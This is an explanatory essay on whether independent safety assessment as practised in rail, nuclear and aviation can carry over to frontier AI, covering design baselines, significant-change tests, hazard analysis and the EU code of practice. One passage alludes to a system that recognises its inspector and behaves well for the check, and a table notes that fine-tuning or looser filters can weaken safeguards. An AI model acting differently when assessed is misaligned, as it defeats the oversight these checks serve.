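# Where the rail, nuclear and aviation assessor model breaks down for frontier AI

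## What independent safety assessors do in rail, nuclear power and aviation

In an independent safety assessment, someone other than the builder of a hazardous system examines the argument that the system is safe, normally before it enters service. This is a routine part of introducing a new signalling system, nuclear reactor or airliner. Assessors may work for a government regulator, an accredited inspection firm or, under certain conditions, a separate department of the company whose system they assess. Engineers with experience of these industries have begun to ask how much of the practice would carry over to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them.

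A few terms recur in all three industries. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a worn brake or a stuck valve. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a hazard that could kill hundreds of people may still carry a low risk if it almost never leads to an accident. Designers reduce risk by changing the design or adding protection. The risk they cannot remove is the residual risk, which a named party has to accept. A safety case sets out, step by step, the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, writes the safety case. The assessor, a person or body independent of those who built it, judges whether the safety case is sound.

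British nuclear inspectors use "safety case" to mean all the documents in which a developer demonstrates safety. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), readers must be able to trace claims through arguments to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a reactor core will stay cool if the grid supply fails, argue that either of two separately powered pumps can do the job alone, and provide pump tests, flow calculations and failure records as evidence. An assessor can challenge any of the three. The claim may omit a situation that matters, the argument may omit a cause that disables both pumps at once, or the tests may have used a different model of pump. This definition of a safety case comes from the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, which are under revision. The Nuclear Industry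 Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

### Rail: an assessor whom the developer appoints

Mainline railways in Britain and the European Union follow the same basic procedure, the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment. Its legal source is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, explains the procedure in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024). The procedure applies to changes to the railway's equipment, operation or organisation that the developer, called the proposer in rail law, judges to be significant.

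The proposer starts with a system definition, which describes the system's purpose, functions, boundary and interfaces, its operating conditions, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. The definition must cover normal, degraded and emergency operation. Its interfaces include those with people, such as a driver reading a cab display or a motorist at a level crossing. If the proposer does not yet know where the equipment will be used, it assumes the intended or most likely environment and records that assumption as a limit on use. Whoever later puts the equipment into service must compare the assumption with the real conditions.

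Engineers next use established techniques to search for every reasonably foreseeable hazard. In failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each component could fail and work out what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace it back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They may set a hazard aside only if its risk is negligible, either because the event is extraordinarily rare (the Office of Rail and Road's example is a meteorite strike) or because it does so little harm (a paper cut). The regulator expects few hazards to be set aside this way.

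For each hazard that remains, the proposer must show that the risk is acceptable, using one or more of three risk acceptance principles. One is to apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard when engineers follow it correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard and either widely accepted in the rail sector or justified to the assessor. A standard from aviation or shipping can qualify if the proposer shows that it works for railways.

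The proposer can instead compare the new system with a reference system, an existing one that has an acceptable safety record and would still be approved today. The two must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. A good service history is rarely enough for equipment that must almost never fail, because such failures are too rare to show up in the record. The proposer must therefore also show that the new system meets the old one's safety requirements, including its redundancy and underlying engineering principles.

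Proposers need the remaining option, explicit risk estimation, when no code or comparable system covers the hazard. They identify the event that could injure people, the failures and errors that could lead to it, and the controls already in place. They estimate, in words or numbers, how often the event would happen and how bad its consequences would be. They then look for further controls until they have reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", the general test in British safety law. The procedure also supplies numerical targets for failures of some electronic functions. Proposers may use different principles for different hazards. They log each hazard, its safety measures and the party responsible for it in a hazard record.

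An assessment body then judges how the proposer applied this process and the results. The proposer must appoint the body at the earliest appropriate stage. The Office of Rail and Road recommends involving it from the start of a project, so that it can follow the hazard record as it develops and perhaps observe tests. The body must be accredited or officially recognised for the relevant field of railway work, but it can be part of the proposer's own organisation. In that case the proposer must show that the assessors are independent, for instance because they report to different managers, took no part in developing the safety measures and are free from undue commercial influence. An outside body may be needed if the project is complex or the proposer lacks the skills to analyse the system.

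In-house assessors are tolerated because experts are scarce. Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body*, written for the European Union Agency for Railways, says that proposers in some railway specialisms cannot always find the necessary expertise outside their organisation, and that competence may then matter more than full independence. The note is stricter about what assessors may do once appointed. They may point out where the proposer has failed to comply, but they may not suggest a fix, because they would then be judging their own solutions.

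Assessors check the proposer's work without repeating it, for example by examining a sample or following particular items through the whole process. They look at whether the system definition is adequate, the list of hazards looks complete, the proposer has applied the acceptance principles correctly and the evidence shows compliance with the safety requirements. They then write a safety assessment report that sets out the scope and limits of the assessment, any non-compliance and their conclusions. The proposer may disagree with the report but must record and justify any disagreement. It must then sign a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and risks to an acceptable level.

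This limits the rail assessor's power. The proposer decides whether to go ahead and remains responsible for safety. If a new train or signalling system also needs official authorisation, the assessor's report goes to the Office of Rail and Road, which accepts the proposer's declaration unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Jovicic writes that the assessor judges whether the residual risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. But the Office of Rail and Road, in its advice on organisational changes, says the assessor judges only whether the risk assessment was adequate and its conclusions reasonable, and leaves acceptance of the risk to the proposer.

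### Nuclear power: a regulator that assesses by sampling

In Britain's nuclear industry, the assessor is the state regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines new reactor designs through Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary process that takes place before or alongside an application to build on a particular site. The Environment Agency runs a parallel assessment of environmental protection. The developer, normally the reactor vendor, is called the "requesting party" and pays the regulator's costs. Four designs entered the first round in 2007. Vendors withdrew two, and the other two completed the process. Holtec's SMR-300 finished its assessment in March 2026 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *New reactors*), and in September 2026 the government directed regulators to start assessing X-energy's Xe-100 (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026).

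The process has three steps, and the regulator looks more closely at each one.

1. Initiation. The two sides agree the scope of the assessment, and the requesting party identifies where its existing documents fall short of British expectations. Under changes that the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) announced in May 2026, this step now counts as preparation, separate from the assessment of the design itself.
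2. Fundamental assessment. Inspectors examine the main safety and security claims, together with the methods and standards behind them, and look for "showstoppers", problems that might rule the design out altogether.
3. Detailed assessment. Inspectors turn to the evidence and check whether the requesting party has applied its stated methods properly.

The regulator holds a readiness review before each new step. It proceeds only once the requesting party has satisfactorily finished the previous step in every technical topic and can supply the documents for the next. A full assessment typically covers 22 topics, including chemistry, structural integrity, human factors and severe accidents.

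Even a regulator with a team of specialists cannot read everything in a reactor's safety case. Inspectors review the top-level claims and arguments broadly, then sample the supporting material. They concentrate on areas where a weakness would be most serious, but also include some where the risk is lower or seems least well controlled. Faults in the sample may indicate generic weaknesses elsewhere in the safety case. Inspectors can commission research and run their own confirmatory calculations, at the requesting party's expense. When they find a possible shortfall, they raise a formal observation, or an issue if it could block approval, and the requesting party must reply with a plan for resolving it.

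At the end of the detailed step, the regulator can issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which means it is confident that the reactor could be built and operated safely and securely on a suitable site in Great Britain. If significant but solvable problems remain, it may issue an interim confirmation that lists them. If it finds an unacceptable shortfall, it issues no confirmation. Assessments that have a narrower scope or stop after the second step end in a statement of what inspectors examined and where gaps remain. A confirmation lasts ten years and comes with findings that a future operator must resolve, such as questions that depend on the site or on equipment not yet chosen.

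None of these outputs has legal force. A company can skip the process and apply directly for a site licence, and according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, some now do. The regulator's binding powers come from licensing. The Office's *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations* explains that a company needs a licence before it starts installing safety-related plant, and that the licence holder typically needs consent before safety-related construction begins. The regulator can also set legally binding hold points where the risk changes significantly, and work must stop there until the regulator is satisfied. A negative design assessment therefore matters mainly as a warning of what the same regulator may later refuse.

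The Office for Nuclear Regulation also declines some assessments. If a vendor asked it to approve a novel control system without supplying the rest of the plant design, it would refuse, on the grounds that it cannot qualify a component that might be used in a range of applications. Inspectors need to know what the component controls and what happens to the reactor when it fails before they can call it safe.

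### Aviation: approval of a type, with delegated checks

In aircraft certification, by contrast, the regulator and the manufacturer first agree on a set of rules, and the manufacturer then shows that its design complies with them. *How it Works* (2026), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides this work into seven phases.

The manufacturer applies to the FAA and describes the proposed aircraft and its intended use. The FAA then establishes the certification basis, the rules that this particular design must satisfy. If existing rules don't fit a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions for it, grant an exemption, or accept a different means of reaching equivalent safety. The manufacturer next drafts certification plans that list the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to demonstrate compliance with each regulation. The FAA reviews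 the plans and settles the acceptance criteria before the main tests begin, which makes it harder for either side to change the criteria once results come in.

While the manufacturer builds the aircraft, the FAA audits its factory and quality system. During the test phase, FAA staff check the engineering data in detail. They also carry out conformity inspections, comparing the prototype with the design on paper, because a flight test is evidence about the design only if the aircraft matches it. The FAA authorises and oversees the official flight tests, and the manufacturer corrects any problems found.

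If the FAA finds that the design meets every requirement, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design of the aircraft and all its component parts. A separate production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies in quantity if each conforms to the approved design. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, the applicant must show that it complies with all applicable requirements, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify in a statement that it has complied.

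Through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA appoints organisations in the industry to carry out some of its functions. Staff in an organisation's ODA unit may, for example, inspect a finished aircraft and issue its airworthiness certificate. imibo's *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)* notes that individual delegates can be company employees. The FAA order that governs delegated organisations also allows some design approvals to rest on the applicant's own showing of compliance, without specific approvals from the unit's members.

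The FAA dates the use of delegation to the 1920s. In *Airworthiness Certification*, it rejects the description "self-certification". It argues that delegation multiplies the expertise available under strict oversight, and says its own staff remain directly involved with new and novel features. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the independence of the check depend on whether the FAA supervises its delegates well and whether someone tells it which features are new. Aviation thus faces the same trade-off as rail between expertise and independence from the developer, even though its assessor is a government agency with the power to refuse approval.

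### Eight steps, and where AI disturbs them

These different institutions share an engineering process. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets it out in eight steps, with an autopilot as the main example. Bloomfield and Rushby have long worked on the assurance of critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will operate. For an autopilot this includes the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, and the sensors with the ways they fail.
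2. System requirements. They state what the system must achieve in that world, such as keeping the aircraft within a band of altitude, and leave aside how it will do so.
3. Hazard analysis. They look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements could together lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when no one has commanded it.
4. Safety requirements. They set constraints on the system, including acceptable failure rates and layers of defence. In civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure.
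5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce all the hazards, including those that the safety measures introduce. A fire suppression system in an electronics bay can itself fail, so they must analyse that failure too, and repeat the exercise until no new hazards emerge.
6. System specification. They describe how the system will work. If this exposes a new hazard, they return to the previous step.
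7. Implementation and verification. They build the system and establish that both the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. The more critical the system, the more independent the verifiers must be of the builders.
8. Assurance case. They assemble the argument that all of this is enough to justify the top-level safety claim, so that others can challenge it and someone can decide whether to put the system into service.

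According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis (examining software without running it) and testing. These methods are slow and expensive, but engineers know how to use them. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents to the fifth step. The builders followed the specification, but engineers had failed to notice that its safety requirements left a hazard uncovered, often because of an earlier mistake about the environment or the hazards.

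AI causes problems in both halves of this process, for different reasons. Any machine learning system makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, even a narrow one that only recognises obstacles on a railway track. Traditional verification largely depends on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance. This is seldom possible for behaviour learned from data, because engineers do not have strong knowledge of how the system operates in a given instance.

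General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult. Their developers intend them as components for a wide range of applications, so at the time of assessment the environment, the users and the surrounding safeguards are largely unknown. Without a known environment, there is little for a hazard analysis to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building particular applications must carry out these steps, and that the useful question for the model's developer is which general claims would help those companies most. They add that assuming the worst case is a plausible alternative, but criticise international commitments on AI safety for not explaining how governments and companies selected the worst cases they cover.

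The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Britain's nuclear regulator likewise declines to assess a control system in isolation. Rail comes closest to an exception, since a manufacturer can have a product assessed under assumed conditions and leave the train operator to assess how it fits a particular route. That arrangement works because railway products have a narrow range of uses and the next proposer in the chain has a legal duty to check the assumptions. A frontier model has no comparable limit on its uses. The assessment steps that frontier models disrupt most are also the ones that aviation still gets wrong despite its experience.

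### When the assessor role fails

Two aviation disasters show how badly independent assessment can fail. The first involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, which had a safety case and an independent adviser. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had come into contact with a hot surface or another ignition source in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection.

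Regulations from September 2002 required safety cases for British military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, published its findings in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers, according to passages in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. These failings were more serious because the inquiry regarded the safety case as the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had lain dormant for years, as extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* show. Haddon-Cave also thought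 that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have served as a warning.

The inquiry held all three organisations responsible and criticised ten individuals by name. Nobody had used the safety document to search for ways the aircraft might kill its crew, even though the arrangement had, on paper, everything an assessment needs, including an author who knew the aircraft, a customer with an interest in safety and an independent party to review the work. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a commentary by the safety consultancy Risktec, takes its title from the inquiry's criticism of a culture that produced documents in place of safety. Haddon-Cave proposed shorter "Risk Cases", written in-house and easy to understand. According to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the Ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent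 military airworthiness authority.

The Boeing 737 MAX had passed civil type certification before two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor measuring the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the crashes as a typical, if egregious, failure of requirements validation, because no one had dealt properly with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor. Better verification of the software would not have helped much, since the requirements themselves were unsafe.

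Boeing had the MAX approved as an amendment to the certificate of an older 737. In December 2020, the US Congress told the FAA to change how it handles such amendments for large aircraft. The law, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, requires applicants to disclose all new systems and intended changes known to them in a single document at the start. This matters because assessors in all these industries examine what the developer shows them, so an omission at the start can affect the rest of the assessment.

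Assessors can also fail by asking for too much. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers accepted a review's finding that British nuclear regulation had become fragmented, overly cautious and too slow for national energy and defence needs. Such delay does harm, though the harm is harder to see than a crash. Frontier AI should therefore be compared with an institution that sometimes misses fatal hazards and sometimes holds up useful technology, and whose failures have usually led to reform.

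### Six things the assessor needs

Despite their differences, assessors in the three industries rely on the same six conditions. The first four are explicit in their procedures, but the last two are easier to overlook because they are rarely in doubt for railways, reactors and aircraft.

1. A fixed design. The nuclear regulator agrees a date on which the requesting party freezes the documents that define the plant, and the safety case must match that version exactly. A type certificate likewise approves one recorded design.
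2. A hazard model, meaning a dependable account of how the system could cause harm in its environment. Engineers build it from physics, known ways in which components fail, and the record of past accidents.
3. Evidence that assessors can trace to the design. They must be able to follow a safety claim down to the test or calculation that supports it, and confirm that the item under test was the item in the design.
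4. Enough time. If documents arrive late or fall short, the nuclear regulator can postpone the next step, and the reactor stays unbuilt in the meantime.
5. A bounded attacker. The UK government defines the threat that a nuclear plant's security must withstand, so neither the vendor nor the inspector has to imagine every possible enemy.
6. A system with no goals of its own. A relief valve may stick during an inspection or work perfectly and fail the following week, but it cannot recognise the inspector and open on time to make a good impression.

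## No fixed design to assess

An assessor's verdict applies to one version of a system. Engineers call the recorded version the design baseline. They use configuration control, a set of procedures for recording and approving changes, to keep the baseline, the safety case and the product consistent. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a test result from January still applies to the system people are using in June.

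### How a baseline works

British nuclear assessment uses a frozen list of the documents that define the plant, called the design reference, as its baseline. The requesting party may still change the design after the freeze, but each change must go through a procedure that the Office for Nuclear Regulation has agreed. Under this procedure, committees sort changes by their potential effect on safety and security, and the regulator is notified of the more significant ones. If a large change arrives late, the regulator decides whether to admit it. A separate master list records the latest version of every document in the submission. The approval cites both lists, so a future operator can find out exactly which documents the inspectors had.

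In aviation, the baseline is the type design. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *21.A.31 Type design*, it includes the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing methods, the limits that keep the aircraft airworthy in service, and any other data needed to judge later aircraft by comparison. Manufacturing methods matter because two wings built to the same drawing can differ in strength if one factory treats the metal differently.

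A baseline is useful only with a rule for deciding which changes reopen the assessment. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All other changes are major, apart from some special categories such as noise, and the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. If the FAA decides that a change is significant, the manufacturer generally has to meet current rules instead of those under which the aircraft was first approved. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. For the most extensive changes, the Code of Federal Regulations'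 *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate.

The Federal Aviation Administration considers each change to an aircraft together with all relevant earlier ones. According to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, this rule was necessary because incremental approvals had produced aircraft that differed significantly from the originals. The same document says manufacturers need not produce new evidence for areas that a change leaves unaffected. A company that fits new seats, for example, does not have to repeat its wing tests. This saves a great deal of work, but only because engineers can show which areas a change leaves unaffected.

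### The rail test for a significant change

On the railways, independent assessment becomes compulsory when a change affects safety and is significant. The European Commission regulation gives six criteria:

1. Failure consequence: the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
2. Novelty: whether the change is new to the railway sector, or new to the organisation making it.
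3. Complexity: how complicated the change is.
4. Monitoring: whether the organisation can observe the changed system throughout its life and intervene when necessary.
5. Reversibility: whether it can go back to the earlier system.
6. Additionality: whether the change is significant when combined with recent safety-related changes that the organisation had judged insignificant.

The regulation sets no thresholds or weights, so the Office of Rail and Road suggests a method. The proposer begins with additionality, because it determines what counts as the change. If change A follows changes B and C, and all three came after the proposer last applied the full risk management process, it judges them together. It then uses novelty and complexity to estimate how uncertain the outcome is, and considers that uncertainty alongside the failure consequence. The change is significant if both are high and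 not significant if both are low. For cases in between, the proposer uses monitoring and reversibility to decide.

Proposers may not split a significant change into small pieces to avoid the process. But they decide for themselves, by expert judgement, whether a change is significant, and the assessor cannot question that decision. The regulator may check their records afterwards.

### One AI update, six criteria

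Suppose a developer runs an AI assistant on its own servers and had it fully assessed in January. By June, the developer has retrained the model twice. It now plans another round of post-training (further training that adjusts a finished model's skills and behaviour), this time on programming tasks. It also plans to add a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer.

Additionality requires the developer to judge the new version against January's, which is easy if it has kept the old files. Adding up the effects of successive changes is harder. A railway engineer can take a heavier carriage, a longer train and a new brake valve and calculate their joint effect on stopping distance. But successive rounds of training alter the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so the developer has no separate effects to add up and has to test the new version afresh.

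The novelty criterion is easy to apply to this update but gives a misleading result. The developer has post-trained models many times and command-line tools are common, so neither part is new to the company or the industry. However, the criterion is meant to catch changes that may not behave as predicted, and a familiar training method can still give a model an ability that its predecessors lacked.

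The update rates "high" on complexity, but so would almost any update. The tool may need only a few hundred lines of code, yet it lets the model combine any commands the computer accepts. Post-training may adjust billions of weights, and the developer cannot say what most of the adjustments do, but that would also be true if the training only made the assistant's replies shorter.

The developer can say much more about the failure consequence of the tool than of the training round. If commands run in an isolated environment with no network connection, the model might destroy the files inside but could not send them to anyone. The isolation counts as an outside barrier if the developer has tested it. The worst case for the training round depends on what the model has learned and where customers use it, and the developer does not fully know either.

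AI developers can partly answer the Office of Rail and Road's questions about monitoring. A developer that hosts its own model can log every command, which is closer observation than most railway equipment receives. But the regulator also asks whether warnings would come early enough to prevent harm, and whether staff have procedures for acting on them. A warning may come too late for a model with the wrong permissions, which could delete a database in seconds. The logs also will not show what someone does with dangerous instructions after the conversation ends.

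AI does best on reversibility. The Office of Rail and Road notes that engineering changes usually cannot be reversed, whereas a company hosting an AI model may be able to restore an earlier model within minutes. But it cannot restore a customer's deleted files or withdraw weights it has already published.

The developer can therefore say which versions to compare, how bad a failure of the tool could be, how it would notice some failures and how it would restore the old model. It cannot say in advance what the training will change, which is what an assessor would most want to know. Under the regulator's method, the update would probably count as significant because its outcome is uncertain and the consequences could be severe. But nearly every retraining would count as significant for the same reasons. A developer that wanted an update to count as not significant could stress that the change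 is familiar and easy to reverse, and under the rail rules the assessor would have no power to object.

### Changes that leave the model alone

An update can leave the weights unchanged. The AI system people use has several parts, and changing any of them can alter what the system can do.

| Part | What it is | How a change can matter |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions given to the model before the user's message | New instructions can make it plan before acting, or remove a restriction |
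| Tools | Search, code execution and other software the model can operate | A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to attempt one |
| Memory | Information kept from earlier sessions | The system can pursue a project for weeks, or retain a malicious instruction |
| Scaffold | Software that divides a task into steps and feeds results back to the model | Several copies can check one another's work and finish tasks that defeat a single copy |
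| Safeguards | Filters and monitors around the model | A looser filter exposes abilities the model already had |
| Inference compute | The computation spent on producing an answer | Longer reasoning or more attempts can raise the success rate |
| User fine-tuning | Further training by a customer | It can add specialist skill or weaken the model's refusals |

More inference compute can improve the results a user gets from an unchanged model, for example by allowing repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 20% chance on one attempt becomes about 67% over five, which is a large gain if the user can recognise a correct answer.

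Evaluators change the same parts of a model's setup to find out how capable it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' testing with the EU's code of practice. The code lists tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning, prompts and computation as examples of things to adapt. The paper also describes cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could generate, and weapons-related tests that reported results over five attempts. A capability result therefore applies to the model in the configuration tested, and customers may later find a configuration that makes it more capable.

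### Unknown uses are a separate problem

Developers keep changing their models and do not know all the ways people will use them. Either problem can occur without the other. A model whose weights were published two years ago may be as fixed as any aircraft, but other people can still build it into products its developer did not anticipate. A camera system that detects obstacles on one railway line has a known use even if its maker retrains it every week. Better version records would help with the camera system but would do little about the published model.

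British nuclear inspectors refuse to assess a control system in isolation, and they apply similar reasoning to incomplete plants. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), since replaced by a newer edition, allowed only a limited statement instead of a full confirmation for a single reactor module examined without its interactions with neighbouring modules. If a partial design relied on safety-related systems outside the assessment, the regulator would decline the work because the result would not be "meaningful". A general-purpose AI model is incomplete in much the same way. The safety of a medical adviser built on one depends partly on the hospital's records, staff and checks, which the model's developer does not supply.

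Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would therefore direct regulation at the deployed system and its setting. They want safety arguments to cover whole systems, and application builders to have access to model developers' evidence. When a system has a specific purpose, such as logistics, engineers can identify its hazards and work out how dependable it needs to be. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is much harder for a general model given a few prompts and control of a computer. Correct behaviour is difficult to specify, and harm may come from a capability that works well, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

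The proposal suits the medical adviser better than the weapons case. Someone seeking help with a weapon can choose the product with the weakest protection, so a sound assessment of one product is weak evidence of how dangerous the underlying model is. Developers also use new models internally before any outside product exists. An assessor would need to examine both the model and the important systems built on it, with a separate baseline for each.

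### Reactors change too

One objection is that the older industries do not have fixed designs either. The Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in Somerset uses the EPR, a French-designed pressurised water reactor. In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building the plant, said that it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, and that these had added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

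The Office for Nuclear Regulation investigated its own part in this in *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024). It believes about 5,000 of the changes date from the basic design phase between 2014 and 2018, and the other 2,000 from detailed design in 2019. The company classed only 7% of the detailed-phase changes as having a significant impact, or roughly 140 if the total was 2,000, and some of those affected cost or schedule but not nuclear safety. The original design assessment had dealt with 82 changes, 28 by the end of its main stage and 54 while the vendors were resolving outstanding issues.

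One of the changes added a short length of straight pipe to the primary coolant circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. An engineer can find the pipe on a drawing, identify the welds and calculations it affects, and leave the rest of the safety case alone. The vendors also revised their method for ranking equipment by its importance to safety. This led to changes in areas such as spent fuel cooling, but they found that civil structures needed no design changes.

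The nuclear regulator could not itemise the 7,000 changes, had no breakdown of the first 5,000, and could not establish whether the comparison with the French plant was like for like. It was also judging its own influence, which is a reason for some caution about its conclusion that the changes it reviewed were proportionate. Still, the vendors and the regulator could discuss a particular change in terms of the components and safety claims it affected.

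AI developers can store an exact copy of a model's weights and confirm years later that it is unchanged, and in that respect they can keep better records than reactor builders. But they cannot trace the effects of a change. After a round of training, they cannot identify which safety claims are unaffected, as an aircraft manufacturer can after fitting new seats. They have to assume that any behaviour may have shifted and repeat the relevant tests. Reactor designs also change, but engineers can usually trace the effects through the safety case.

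### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to document what the system consists of. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety analysis needs an adequate model of the system, which may be as basic as an architecture diagram that experts use to look for hazards. For frontier AI, this system model would list each part in the table above, with its version, its permissions and the organisation that controls it. Writing one takes little effort, yet outside reviewers found none in a safety case from Google DeepMind.

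The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already requires some of this information. It applies to developers that sign it and have general-purpose models advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risks. They must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions in use, gives the system prompt and includes a dated log whenever they update the report. They must also keep a description of how the model fits into larger systems, as far as they know. This description may be incomplete because much of the integration happens at other companies. The code uses "model" for a family of versions with different tools, training and safeguards, so an assessor still has to establish which versions each test covered.

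A developer can combine a system description with a scope of applicability, which states the conditions under which the safety case holds. Reactor vendors do this when they assume a generic site with a certain population density, earthquake hazard and weather. The Office for Nuclear Regulation prefers assumptions severe enough to cover a range of real sites. An AI developer could similarly test its model with powerful tools, generous computation and few safeguards, and claim safety only up to that level. Testing under severe conditions works well for earthquakes, since a building that survives a strong one should survive a weaker one. Tools and scaffolds can't be ranked by severity in the same way, and people will invent new ones after the assessment. A developer can enforce its limits on a model it hosts, but has little control over how people use published weights.

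The European Commission code deals with this partly through a safety margin, which must allow for capability gains after the assessment. Developers must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. They must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or if something else materially undermines the justification, such as more post-training, new tools or extra inference compute. If the cause is a deliberate change to a model already on the market, they must complete a full reassessment before releasing the change. This resembles the FAA's test of whether certification assumptions still hold, which is more useful for AI than a test of whether a change is novel. But the duty applies only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been undermined, so, as in rail, the party making the change is the first to decide whether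 it matters.

Full reassessment would be excessive for many small updates, so the code has a lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares its model with a reference model that already counts as safe, and must justify the comparison in its report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a model proven to be comparably safe does not need testing by independent outside evaluators. The developer may also skip six-monthly updates and publication of a report summary. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the comparison as based on benchmark results and similar architecture, so usually only the reference model's developer has enough information to make it.

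The railways' reference systems are a precedent, but a good record there is not enough without the same underlying safety requirements. Two AI models can get the same score on a benchmark and fail on different questions. Small differences can also accumulate if each version becomes the reference for the next, so every new version should be compared with one that had a full assessment, as the rail rule on additionality requires. The lighter route is reasonable for minor updates and less capable models, but it offers little help with a model more capable than any before it, because no suitable reference exists.

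Medical device regulation offers another approach. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that reads X-rays might get advance permission to retrain it for a new type of scanner if accuracy stays above an agreed level.

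Frontier developers could make similar plans for prompt edits, filter settings and new tools with fixed permissions. Each plan would specify the tests, the pass marks and the results that would require the developer to restore the old version. Developers who follow the EU code already give a high-level account of how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, but that account is not an approved plan with pass marks. Most such plans would still exclude post-training to improve general ability, because the developer cannot describe beforehand everything the model will learn. Approving a plan broad enough to cover this training would mean approving changes that nobody had yet examined.

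## Hazard analysis without physical models or failure rates

Even if a developer froze its model's design, an assessor would still need to know how the model could cause harm. In rail, nuclear and aviation, engineers work this out from physics and long records of how parts fail, and they often arrive at a number that the assessor can compare with an agreed limit. Developers have neither physical models nor failure records for most of the harms people fear from frontier AI.

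### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to show that an airliner's systems are safe. The manufacturer classifies each possible failure by its effects, and the more severe the effects, the rarer the failure must be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average frequency |
|---|---|---|
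| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

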